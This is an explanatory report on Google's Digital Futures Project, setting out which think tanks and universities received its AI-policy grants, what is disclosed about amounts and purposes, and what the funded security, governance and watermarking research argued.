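# Google's Digital Futures Project: who received grants and what each grant paid for

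## How the Digital Futures Fund works and what Google discloses

On 11 September 2023, Google launched the Digital Futures Project, a programme of research grants, meetings and public debate about AI policy. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, makes the grants, mostly to think tanks and universities. They come from the Digital Futures Fund, which held $20 million at the start and had grown to over $35 million by April 2026. The first ten grantees were all American, and recipients in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America followed. Google has published the size of the fund and the names of many recipients, but it is harder to find out what each grant paid for.

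Google.org is part of Google and calls itself a "corporate philanthropy" in its *Impact Report 2025* (2025). Its funding began with a 2004 promise by Google's founders to devote staff time and about 1% of the company's equity and profits to large social problems. Google.org and Google's employees have since given nearly $6 billion to some 3,600 nonprofits, universities and other institutions. Most of the work they fund is practical, such as AI courses, flood warnings and a satellite system that spots wildfires. Research on AI policy, an area in which governments may regulate Google, is a small and rather different part of Google.org's giving.

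### The launch and the later rounds

Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink, a director at Google.org, announced the fund in a 2023 post on Google's blog, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*. She promised support for "independent thinkers" and set out three groups of questions. On security, she asked how AI will affect global security and how institutions and businesses can use it to protect themselves. On work and the economy, she asked what AI will do to jobs, how to prepare workers for the change, and how governments can use AI to raise productivity. On governance, she asked which structures and cross-industry efforts best promote "responsible AI innovation".

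Of the ten recipients, the Aspen Institute and the Brookings Institution work across most of public policy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are foreign-policy and defence institutes, and the Institute for Security and Technology works on the security risks of new technologies. The R Street Institute favours free markets. The Leadership Conference Education Fund comes from the civil rights movement, MIT Work of the Future is a university research group, and SeedAI is a nonprofit that works on AI policy. Axios' launch-day exclusive, *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund*, lists all of them except the Leadership Conference Education Fund and gives no further detail about their projects.

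Google added more money in stages. On 28 November 2023, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told a business summit that Google.org was committing €5 million to a European fund "as part of the global Project" (transcript in Walker, 2023, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*). Soon afterwards, Google announced six recipients on other continents in *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America*. On 14 April 2026, Maggie Johnson, the head of Google.org, added $15 million for a new group of institutions. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) also rearranged the themes, keeping work and the economy, combining security and governance under one heading, and adding "innovation and infrastructure", which includes the energy that AI requires.

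| Announcement | Sum | Recipients named | Project for each? | Amount for each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosselink, September 2023 | $20 million | 10 | No | No |
| Walker, November 2023 | €5 million | 4 | No | No |
| Google, late 2023 | None given | 6 | Yes | No |
| Johnson, April 2026 | $15 million | 4 | No | No |

The exact total is unclear because Walker did not say whether the €5 million for Europe (about $5.5 million at the time) was part of the first $20 million or additional to it. Johnson's figure of "over $35 million globally" fits better with the European money being part of the original fund, since the $20 million and the $15 million already make $35 million. But her figure would also be true if the European money was extra, which would bring the total above $40 million.

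### What other funders publish

Gosselink did not give a project or an amount for any of the ten recipients. Google gave more detail in its later post on six nonprofits, which includes a sentence on what each will study. Google.org does disclose grant amounts elsewhere. The *Impact Report 2025* lists $10 million for the Raspberry Pi Foundation's AI lessons, $5 million for AI training in South-East Asia and $2 million for an app that warns Indian cotton farmers of pests, but it does not mention the Digital Futures Fund.

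Several funders of the same institutions publish both figures and purposes. Open Philanthropy, which has a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* is a database with a line on each award. Its entries for 2025 include three of Google's first ten grantees:

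- Brookings, $350,000 for its AI Equity Lab's research on the effects of AI and its policy guidance
- the Aspen Institute, $1,250,000 for public understanding and policy debate around AI
- the Institute for Security and Technology, $400,000 for work on evaluating and reducing the risks of large language models

The Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant page *Center for a New American Security* (2024) describes a single two-year grant in a full paragraph, with details as specific as a shared glossary of terms for unofficial talks with China and Russia on military AI.

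These disclosures are incomplete. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose, for example, would cover almost anything CNAS might write about AI policy. But readers can still learn how much money was involved and roughly what it was for. Google's announcement gives neither the amount nor the purpose of its first ten grants.

### Looking for the amounts

The grantees' donor lists supply some of the missing information, and Brookings's comes closest to giving a grant amount. For July to December 2023, the half-year in which Google launched the fund, the Brookings Institution (2024) listed Google.org among its contributors of $2 million and above, and Google, Inc. separately at $250,000 to $499,999. If the Google.org money was a Digital Futures grant, it was at least a tenth of the original $20 million. But Brookings did not say what the money was for, and Google was a donor before the fund existed.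 The Brookings Institution's *1st half fiscal year 2023 contributors list* (2023) shows Google, Inc. at $500,000 to $999,999 for the second half of 2022.

The following years do not clear this up. The Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll* (2026) lists neither Google nor Google.org for July 2024 to June 2025, and Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously. For the second half of 2025, the Brookings Institution (2026) again listed Google.org, this time at $500,000 to $999,999. This pattern could result from one large payment at the start of a multi-year grant, followed by a new grant, or from gifts for something else.

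Other institutions' disclosures are less specific. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists Google at $550,000 to $999,999 for the year to June 2024, under both the Corporate Circle, a group of business donors, and Carnegie's technology programme. The split between the two is not public. CNAS lists Google LLC at $250,000 to $499,999 for the year to September 2024. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Google at $100,000 to $249,999. That page is undated, but CSIS's *Our Donors* describes the current lists as covering October 2024 to September 2025.

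CNAS and CSIS both name the operating company rather than Google.org, so these entries may record ordinary corporate sponsorship. If CNAS recorded its Digital Futures grant under Google LLC and received all of it that year, the grant was below $500,000, but the list doesn't confirm either condition.

US tax filings are of limited help. Private foundations must list their grants on an annual return, Form 990-PF, and the McGovern Foundation directs readers to its own. A company that gives money directly doesn't file this return. Charities that receive grants file Form 990, which CNAS links from its website, but the law generally lets them leave donors' names out of the public copy.

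### Tying a piece of work to the fund

Because so few grant amounts and purposes are on record, linking a grant to a publication requires other evidence. The clearest evidence is an advance announcement from Google or the grantee of what the money would pay for, though the finished work may differ from the plan. A funding credit in a report or on an event page applies to the finished work itself. It can still be ambiguous, because Google.org makes many grants and a credit that thanks Google.org may not refer to this fund.

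Google's own lists of supported research are the remaining source, but they need careful reading. The project's overview page, *Supporting AI Innovation*, links to separate pages on governance, security and economic opportunity. The economic opportunity page, *Transforming Economies and Improving Lives Through AI*, has a list of publications after a statement that the project funded research into AI's economic potential. Several of the publications are by grantees, but others are a Google.org report on nonprofits, a Google Research report on the UN's development goals, and a report on climate by Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy.

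Google Research is hardly a grantee of Google in the ordinary sense. Boston Consulting Group could conceivably be one, since Google's description of the fund on that page includes "private sector stakeholders", a category absent from the launch announcement, but nothing on the page shows whether it received a grant. The list also includes a Brookings article on keeping regional development going after early federal awards, whose title has no obvious link to AI. An entry in the list is therefore good evidence that Google wanted to associate a work with the project, but showing that a grant paid for the work requires further evidence, ideally an acknowledgement in the publication.

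A paper's subject does not show that Google's grant paid for it. A CNAS paper on AI and national security fits Google's security questions, but it also fits the work that Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation were paying CNAS to do in the same years. The Carnegie Endowment has a similar overlap. In the fundraising chapter of its 2024 report, the Endowment thanks the Tides Foundation and the McGovern Foundation, which gave $1 million, for supporting its AI initiatives, and does not mention Google as a supporter of them.

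### Independence

Google states beside its list of supported work that the researchers' views are independent and that it "does not endorse any specific proposals or recommendations". People have long disputed whether research on a company's regulation can be independent when that company pays for it, and one of the fund's later grantees was already part of that dispute.

That grantee is the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that Walker named among the first European recipients. *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a March 2018 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, says Google began funding CEPS in 2014, as the European Commission's antitrust investigation of the company intensified. CEPS scholars then began publishing papers opposing the Commission's investigations. In January 2015 one of them, Andrea Renda, opened his remarks at a European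 Parliament forum on internet monopolies by asking "What Internet monopolies?"

The order of events is suggestive, but it would look the same if Google had picked scholars who already agreed with it. The Tech Transparency Project's evidence on American research is also mixed. In an earlier inquiry, the watchdog counted Google-funded studies whether or not they favoured the company, and conceded that some criticised it.

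Critics have also pointed to the case of Barry Lynn, a prominent scholar whom the Washington think tank New America dismissed in 2017. Its main funders included Google and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. New America's president said Lynn had refused to adhere to the institute's standards. *Google's disturbing influence over think tanks*, an opinion article in Business Standard, gave a less favourable account. CNAS has faced a broader complaint about its corporate and defence-industry donors. *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS*, a 2021 Responsible Statecraft article by a co-author of a critical report, asked whether the institute was publishing work that directly promoted those donors' interests.

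The most recent criticism concerns the AI industry as a whole. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied "regulatory capture", in which public bodies come to act in the interest of the companies they oversee. They worked from news articles around large AI events and identified 27 patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Birhane and colleagues report that the most frequent categories were evasion of the law and influence over public discourse and knowledge, and that one of the most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation.

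Evidence of this kind is a reason to notice Google's vocabulary, although it cannot show that any particular grant bought influence. Johnson wrote that the first grantees had looked at how to build "innovation-friendly guardrails", and Google hopes the project will help shape "pro-innovation frameworks" around the world.

The grantees have rules about who controls the text. CNAS accepts each contribution by letter, on the condition that CNAS keeps "full control over any content" the money supports. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace does not let donors approve drafts in advance, choose participants or influence findings, and it refuses any support with a quid pro quo attached. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings policies on independence and integrity* states that all published work represents solely its authors' conclusions.

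If the institutions keep to these rules, Google cannot edit a report it dislikes. The rules have much less to do with which institutions get money and for which questions. CNAS also undertakes to spend donors' money according to their wishes. That is normal in philanthropy and compatible with CNAS keeping editorial control, but it gives the funder a say in the subject. Google chose this fund's themes, and because it builds data centres, it has an obvious stake in the one it added in 2026, the infrastructure and energy needed for "AI leadership". Google might benefit from the choice of question even if a think tank reached its own conclusions. How far that applies to the first ten grants depends on what each institution agreed to study, and the best evidence of that is mostly what the grantees have said.

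## The security projects: Aspen, IST, R Street, CNAS and CSIS

*Strengthening Cybersecurity in an AI-Powered Future*, Google's list of the security research its fund supported, contains eight pieces by the R Street Institute, two by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and one by the Aspen Institute, but none by CNAS or CSIS.

Much of this work concerns the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Attackers have traditionally had an advantage, because a defender must close every gap and an intruder needs to find only one. AI could help either side, since a program that finds flaws in software is useful both to the owner who wants to fix them and to a thief who wants to get in. Google describes one priority of the research as making sure that AI shifts power towards defenders. That wording makes a defenders' advantage the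 goal of the research, but the research partly has to find out whether AI can deliver one.

### Aspen's two futures

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, published *Envisioning Cyber Futures with A.I.* on 9 January 2024 for organisations that use AI tools. Members and affiliates of its US Cybersecurity Group first described a "good place", where AI mostly helps defenders, and a "bad place", where it mostly helps attackers. They then worked out what would lead towards the good one. They had to consider only tools that could plausibly exist within a few years and leave out AI that reasons as well as a human.

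In the good place, AI searches network traffic and login records for odd behaviour, isolates infected machines and rewrites old code in safer programming languages. Defenders stay ahead largely because companies and governments can train their systems on large, reliable collections of data, while criminals have only what they can buy on the black market. In the bad place, criminals ally with rogue states, which give them data and computing power in return for their skills. The criminals use AI to write malicious software for a particular victim and to personalise phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

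Most of the recommendations are ordinary good practice, such as keeping better logs, having people review AI-written code and refusing AI tools that serve no purpose. The most useful part is probably a set of questions for deciding which decisions to hand over to AI: how much human thought a decision needs, how quickly and how often it comes up, how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Aspen Digital also made the bolder suggestion that governments could consider buying the intellectual property for a tool that is dangerous in some uses and licensing it only for the safer ones.

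The paper does not estimate how likely either future is. In the paper's bad place, many organisations depend on the same few AI vendors, so one flaw exposes them all, and AI companies have no clear legal duty to protect their data and models. Yet the paper does not recommend creating such a duty. Its recommendations for industry are to apply existing security practices, share information about threats and build logging into AI products.

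The group behind the paper included four Google employees, one of whom, Yasmin Green, runs Google's Jigsaw unit and was one of the group's chairs. Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and Verizon also had people in the group, and the separate list of working-group participants includes Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business but nobody from Google. If industry did soften the recommendations, Google was only one of several companies with a reason to want that.

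Aspen's disclosures are consistent with Google's claim to have supported the paper, but they don't prove it. Aspen Digital's *Our Funders* lists Google.org as a philanthropic funder and Google Inc. as a corporate one. It also states that only foundations fund the cybersecurity groups, which could include Google.org if Aspen counts it as a foundation. Aspen Institute's *2023 Contributions* (2024) lists Google, LLC in the top band, $1 million or more, without giving a purpose. That figure covers the whole institute, so it gives little indication of this grant's size.

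### R Street's working group

In September 2023 the R Street Institute announced a six-month working group on cybersecurity and AI. The group planned to look at how people use AI in security, review existing and proposed rules, and brief lawmakers and their staff. It had 15 members, including six advisers. One adviser was Charley Snyder, Google's head of security policy, who also belonged to Aspen's US Cybersecurity Group. The other advisers came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the technology company Shift5 and congressional offices.

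Everyone R Street listed under a company or a congressional office was an adviser. The full members came from R Street, universities, a military academy, other policy groups and a software trade association. R Street did not explain how the two roles differed. Snyder's seat gave Google a chance to present its views while the group was forming its own, but the head of security policy at a company of Google's size would be an obvious person to invite even without a grant.

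The eight pieces on Google's list date from January to September 2024. Their subjects include the uses of AI in cybersecurity, security risks to AI systems, and risk tolerance, or how much risk an organisation will accept for the benefits of AI. The last two deal with the Federal Trade Commission's action against market hype and with homeland security. In its summary of the research, Google emphasises that institutions tolerate different levels of risk, so a single set of rules is unlikely to suit them all.

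The group's approach to regulation is clearest in the R Street Institute's *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance*, which Google dates to May 2024. The main problem it identifies in securing AI systems is that auditors have no common standard or reliable measures for judging them. R Street wanted government and business to fund research on such measures, and industries to have frameworks suited to their own weaknesses. It also called for an agreed definition of "open source", the replacement of old systems that cannot run newer defences, and more training, especially for government and military staff and their contractors.

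R Street relied on voluntary good practice for the use of AI. That would suit Google, which would face fewer binding rules, but R Street favours free markets and could easily have reached the same position without Google's money. The paper grew out of the working group's discussions and reports no new data. R Street expected autonomous AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to emerge over the next decade, but by October of the same year IST was reporting that some leading AI companies already used them.

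Neither the working group's announcement nor the governance paper names a funder. The only evidence linking them to the fund is Google's own statement, although Google would have little reason to claim work it had not supported.

### IST's case for the defenders

IST's main report has the best-documented link to the fund of any of these projects. In *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Tang, Saade and Kelly (2024) thank Google.org for funding IST's work on AI in cybersecurity. Such credits usually leave unclear which of Google.org's many grants is meant, but the introduction to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with Tang, Saade and Kelly, names the Digital Futures Project as the source of the money.

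The amount is still unknown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists the Google Community Grants Fund as a supporter, and IST's *2024 Annual Report* thanks a donor "on the recommendation of" the same fund. That wording suggests that an intermediary paid IST on Google's advice. Neither list names Google.org or gives a sum.

Tang and her colleagues wanted to learn how AI was changing the offense-defense balance. They began by reading existing work, including Aspen's paper, but Tang recalled that at first they found nothing that answered their question directly. So they surveyed and interviewed people at established companies, start-ups and consultancies, along with researchers who study attackers. They asked how each organisation used AI for security, whether attackers' behaviour had changed, and what people expected from AI in defence and attack. They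 kept the answers unattributed so that people could speak freely. The interviews led them to read more, and by then more research had appeared.

Tang and colleagues organised the results under five "premises", each with one or more recommendations.

| Premise | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| AI has revolutionised the analysis of content, for both sides | Protect sensitive data from intruders who search it with AI |
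| AI challenges user authentication and dealings between people | Use other ways of detecting deepfakes as well as watermarks; modernise authentication; educate the public |
| AI will make software vastly more secure | Combine human and AI effort to improve code |
| AI will revolutionise security operations | Bring AI into security teams' work, and protect the AI models |
| AI is supercharging attackers' search for targets | Expose as little as possible to the internet, and make critical systems nearly invisible |

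Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, is the clearest example of the first premise. A gang may steal far more than it can read. A language model can translate and summarise the files, pick out the sensitive ones and help the gang decide how much to demand. Defenders can use the same ability to sift reports of new threats.

On authentication, the report describes a finance worker who paid over $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake. Tang and colleagues concluded that passwords, security questions and even some face and voice checks were becoming less reliable. They recommended physical security keys and other methods based on cryptography, which a convincing imitation cannot fool in the same way. They also wanted people who lose their phone or key to be able to prove their identity in person, perhaps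 at a post office or motor vehicle office.

The evidence on whether AI makes software safer is mixed. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams using AI found 22 distinct vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software and automatically repaired 15 of them. But Tang and colleagues also cite a Stanford experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote insecure code more often than people without one on four of five tasks. AI might still make software safer overall if it gets better at finding faults than at introducing them.

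Tang and her colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage in the near term. Defenders know their own networks and how their users normally behave, and a software maker can examine its own source code. Defenders also had help from a growing security industry, and western governments and companies had moved first. The group thought that, among attackers, probably only the most sophisticated states were keeping pace. They called the longer term uncertain and possibly "dismal" for poorly defended organisations.

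This is a reasonable judgement, but the report does not measure the balance. It does not compare successful attacks, losses or the cost of defence over time. Some of its figures on the growth of phishing come from companies that sell protection against it, and many of the people interviewed worked in the same industry. The account of the method does not give the number of respondents. The tenses of the premises, which Tang and her colleagues chose to show timing, also fit the conclusion a little awkwardly. The two premises most favourable to defenders concern what AI *will* do, while the ones about impersonation and the search for targets describe what was already happening. The report gives some present benefits for defenders, such as less tedious work for security analysts, but much of the optimism depends on later improvements.

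Tang and colleagues attribute the hopeful view of AI to leading companies, quote a February 2024 Google paper in support of it, and say they want to suggest how "the case for optimism can be realized". Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, made the same case in the company's *How AI is changing the cybersecurity landscape* (2024). She said language models would give defenders "a much-needed advantage", but warned that attackers would have them too. Vivian Schiller of Aspen Digital, interviewed alongside her, thought the outcome would depend on what industry, civil society and governments did next.

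Google's funding is more likely to have influenced IST's starting point than its answer. The report includes evidence against AI coding tools of the kind Google sells, and it warns about relying on a handful of software companies. But a study designed to show how optimism could prove right will devote more effort to that than a study of how it could fail.

The agreement between Aspen and IST is also weaker evidence than it might look, because the grantees did not reach their views separately. Steve Kelly, who co-wrote the IST report, had taken part in Aspen's working group, and the report reuses Aspen's list of ways in which AI could improve code. According to IST's annual report, IST presented its findings at an October 2024 event in Washington with R Street and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such exchanges are normal and often useful.

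### Who paid for IST's study of open models

The other IST entry on Google's list is harder to connect to the fund. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) examines how the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, change as developers give outsiders more access. It describes seven levels of access. At the lowest, the developer keeps everything private. In the middle, outsiders can send questions to a model on the developer's computers, and at the highest, anyone can download the model and all its components.

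She then compared these levels with six kinds of risk, using a survey, interviews and meetings with AI developers and researchers. Four of the risks rose with access, including criminal misuse and the removal of humans from decisions. A fifth, a race between developers to cut corners, rose at the highest levels, assuming the winner takes the whole market. The risk of reinforcing social bias went up and down as access increased. Brammer relied on the experts' judgement where published research was missing. She concentrated on risks because she thought people already understood the benefits of openness fairly well, so her results cannot show whether openness does more good than harm.

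In the acknowledgements, Brammer thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose money allowed IST "to continue this project", and does not mention Google.org. IST credited the foundation again in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), where IST's chief executive said the work would have been impossible without that support. It did so once more in a later announcement, *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk Reduction*.

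The word "continue" leaves open whether someone else paid for an earlier stage, but the timing makes Google an unlikely candidate. The study took about six months and came out on 13 December 2023, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023). It must have begun around June, three months before Google announced the fund. Google could have contributed later, or arranged its grant before the announcement, but IST credits McGovern. Google's list also has the title slightly wrong and dates the study to December 2024, a year late, so the entry may be a mistake.

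### CNAS, CSIS and the risk of guessing

Google's list includes no work by CNAS or CSIS, and their donor lists don't link Google's money to any publication. The purpose of their 2023 grants is therefore unknown, and may not have been security.

*Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report of September 2025, warns that AI may come to favour attackers. It would fit the fund's security theme well, but Open Philanthropy paid for it.

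IST, with Google's money, found that defenders were ahead, while CNAS, with money from a funder worried about advanced AI, warned that attackers might overtake them. The two reports came out 11 months apart, a long time in AI, and they ask different questions. IST's main conclusion concerns the near term, while CNAS's warning is about what may come later. Both could be right, especially as IST itself called the longer term uncertain, so the difference doesn't by itself show that each funder got the answer it preferred. CNAS is also one of Google's grantees, which makes it harder to use the two reports to compare institutions that take Google's money with those that don't. Detecting an effect of funding would require a number of reports on the same question from about the same time, by comparable authors with different funders.

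A more immediate problem with IST's conclusion is its age. Kelly described the defenders' lead as lasting for the "short- to mid-term", and two years have passed. Part of the argument still holds in 2026, since a company should still know its own network better than an intruder does. But Tang and colleagues also relied on conditions that could change quickly, such as the head start of western companies and the small number of attackers able to keep up. They wrote that AI was making attacks and defences faster and larger without yet creating new capabilities, but they were describing the tools of 2024.

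IST's 2024 report also left AI agents largely out of its analysis, putting them on a "watch list" for future work. Tang told an interviewer that, of the items on that list, agents worried her most. Her co-author Tiffany Saade described how one agent might map a target's weaknesses while another picked the malicious software to exploit them, with both learning from the results. Such agents would let less skilled criminals attempt attacks that once needed an expert team, which would undermine IST's assumption that few attackers could keep pace. Defenders can use agents too, so the advantage has not necessarily passed to attackers, but we cannot tell from the 2024 report who has it now.

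## The governance, work and civil rights projects: Brookings, Carnegie, MIT, the Leadership Conference and SeedAI

Google's *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance*, the project's page on regulation, says that the fund paid for research into different ways of governing AI. The page quotes an article from the Brookings Institution and a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, both on international rules. Neither names Google as a funder, and the Carnegie paper credits three foundations. Both argue that no single world body will be able to govern AI, but they differ on how good or bad that is.

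### Brookings's network of networks

In late 2023 the UN's advisory body on AI called for a global framework with seven layers of work, from building scientific consensus to holding countries to account. The UN secretary-general and the founders of OpenAI had already suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) replied that no existing initiative could manage AI's benefits and risks alone, and that governments should not aim for a single governing body in the foreseeable future. One of the four authors was Andrea Renda of CEPS, who asked "What Internet monopolies?" in 2015.

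Their main reason was that people still have much to learn about AI. Countries can agree on a principle such as fairness, but they find out what it requires only by applying it to many particular uses, and they need companies and outside experts to help. A new treaty body would also take a long time to set up, as the IAEA did. Kerry and colleagues wanted the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the standards organisations and the new AI safety institutes to continue their work in parallel, with the UN setting out a shared vision. They also suggested extending to other countries an American pilot scheme that gives researchers outside the big companies access to data and computing power.

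A year later, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) made the full argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They compared AI governance to the internet, where data can take many routes and one broken link rarely stops it. Similarly, they argued, if talks stall in one forum, countries can make progress in another. They expected some efforts to overlap, but thought the overlap would make the system resilient and let countries see which approaches work.

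Their best example is the G7. Japan proposed in 2016 that the group study AI, the OECD took up the work, and by 2019 it had produced ethical principles that 44 countries eventually adopted. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which dozens of other governments backed. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report on how they follow the code.

This is good evidence that ideas can spread from a small group of rich countries. It is weaker evidence that a network can control risks, because the code is voluntary and the number of governments that support it does not show that companies behave differently. The comparison with the internet also has a weak point, because data can travel by any route only thanks to protocols that every machine follows, and countries that disagree about surveillance or censorship have nothing equivalent. Kerry and colleagues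 concede that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security later.

This approach predates Google's 2023 grant. The authors' joint Brookings and CEPS forum began in 2020, and three of them had published recommendations on international cooperation by 2021. The grant may have helped the forum continue, but the 2025 paper lists Meta and Microsoft as Brookings donors and mentions Google only as a donor member of CEPS. Google is also absent from Brookings's honour roll for the same year.

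### Carnegie's regime complex

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, came out in March 2024, a month after the first Brookings article. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international arrangements with nobody in charge of the whole. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, development banks, a coalition of cities and groups of private investors, each with its own members and rules.

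Klein and Patrick expect AI to follow this pattern because its problems call for different participants. Almost every country should have a say in general principles, but a few countries with the relevant technology may be able to agree on security measures faster. Companies need a formal seat in some bodies but not others. Klein and Patrick divide the work into four functions and examine the institutions proposed as models for each.

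| Function | Proposed models | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Its reports take six or seven years, and AI changes much faster |
| Common standards | UN agencies for aviation and shipping | AI affects every industry, and private companies dominate its development |
| Sharing the benefits | Global vaccine funds; the nuclear treaty's promise of civilian technology | Strict safety conditions could push countries towards China as a supplier |
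| Collective security | The IAEA; export-control groups; early-warning bodies in finance and health | AI spreads more easily than nuclear material, and the US and China are racing |

The IAEA can do its job partly because nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities that are hard to hide. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and since a few countries make nearly all of them, export controls might work. But models would be much harder to control than chips, and governments would have to monitor who uses the models and how. Klein and Patrick therefore think voluntary steps are more likely at first, such as codes of conduct and exchanges of information about military AI.

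Voluntary arrangements can still influence governments. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It rates countries' rules, and banks tend to cut their business with the countries it blacklists, which gives governments a reason to comply. An AI version could discourage companies from operating where standards are low. But rival groups of countries could copy the idea, and poorer countries might see it as another attempt by rich ones to impose their rules.

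Without a coordinator, institutions in a regime complex may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments accountable. A country that dislikes one forum can take its case to another or set up its own. The aims can also conflict, since wider access to powerful AI helps poorer countries but makes misuse easier. Klein and Patrick recommend agreeing on shared principles early and keeping rivals such as China in some of the talks. These remedies look modest beside the problem because, as Klein and Patrick point out, governments already agree on words like "trustworthy" and "fair" while their national rules move apart.

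### How the two proposals differ

Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings, recommend a decentralised system because they think it suits AI best. Klein and Patrick, writing for Carnegie, also see advantages in one, but they mainly expect one to emerge because politics rules out anything tidier, and they ask how to limit the damage. Kerry and colleagues see duplication as a safeguard, while Klein and Patrick count it as a drawback.

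They also draw different lessons from the internet. Kerry and colleagues point to ICANN, which manages internet addresses, as proof that a loose group of engineers, companies and users can run something global for decades. Klein and Patrick see cyberspace as a warning of how far governance can fragment when major powers disagree. Both readings are fair, since countries have kept a common system for moving data without agreeing on censorship or cyberattacks. For AI, the Brookings model seems more convincing for technical standards and testing, and the Carnegie model for security, where a country may gain by refusing to cooperate.

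The papers also differ on the role of companies. Kerry and colleagues include industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies that can find and reduce risks. Klein and Patrick also want companies involved but warn that competition could lead them to sacrifice safety. They think governments may want the final say over any scientific panel whose findings affect regulation, and want ways to check compliance even with voluntary standards.

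Google quotes Klein and Patrick under a heading about the "benefits of a decentralized AI governing model" but leaves out the paper's warnings. Nothing suggests that Google bought the paper's conclusion, though a global company might well prefer common standards to a powerful international inspector. The acknowledgements thank the Ford, Hewlett and Packard foundations, whose money "helped make this research possible". That wording does not rule out other funders, but Google may simply have quoted a paper it liked without funding it.

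Klein and Patrick were right to expect a scientific body to come first. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* says the dialogue is meant to complement existing efforts such as the G7's. That is closer to what the Brookings authors wanted than the "superstructure" over existing networks that Kerry opposed in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024). The rivalry that worried Klein and Patrick has not eased. Members of the Brookings and CEPS forum titled their account of the 2026 meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

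### The guide to watermarking

Google lists *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings guide to watermarking (Srinivasan, 2024), in its security category. Watermarking means putting a pattern into AI-made text, images or sound so that a computer can recognise it later. Srinivasan compared watermarking with three other ways of identifying AI content and judged it the most promising, but far from foolproof.

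In text, the method relies on the fact that a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks among them partly at random. The developer can secretly make certain words more likely, using a rule based on the preceding words. Readers don't notice, but a detector programmed with the rule can count the favoured words. Suppose the rule favours half the vocabulary at each step. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured ones by accident. If the detector finds 140, the text almost certainly came from the model, because chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a million texts.

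This kind of watermarking works only where the model has real choices about what to write. A children's story is easy to watermark, computer code is harder, and a request for the Declaration of Independence leaves no choice because it has one correct answer. Editing the text can weaken the pattern. Each detector recognises only its own developer's watermark, so someone checking a text may have to try many detectors and still not be sure. Anyone who downloads an open model may be able to turn off the watermark by deleting a few lines of code.

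The alternatives have worse problems:

- Some detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content. OpenAI withdrew its own for text because it was too inaccurate. Two detectors for faked images or video of people reached 95% and 96%, but at that rate a platform screening millions of items would make a great many mistakes.
- A developer could store everything its model produces and search the store for matches, at a heavy cost to users' privacy.
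- A file can carry a secure record of its origin, but a screenshot leaves the record behind.

Srinivasan proposed a trusted organisation, perhaps modelled on ICANN, to set standards and keep a public register of watermarked models. It might also run the detectors, so that developers could keep the details of their watermarks secret. The goal would be to mark most content from popular models. Srinivasan thought watermarking would be of little use against election lies, because the people spreading them could still use a model without a watermark.

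Google has a commercial interest in this subject because it makes a watermarking tool, SynthID. Even so, Srinivasan wrote in the guide that attackers could fool tools of this type and that Google had not disclosed how well SynthID worked on audio. The guide has only a general statement about Brookings's donors. It appeared less than four months after Google launched the fund, so some of the work may have begun before the grant.

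### The Global South and the American regions

The Global South entry on Google's list is a webinar rather than a study. Brookings' *Why the Global South has a stake in dialogues on AI governance* describes the 23 October 2023 discussion as a response to a debate that the US and EU had led largely without Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or India. Chinasa Okolo, then a Brookings fellow, was one of the speakers and published a longer commentary nine days later.

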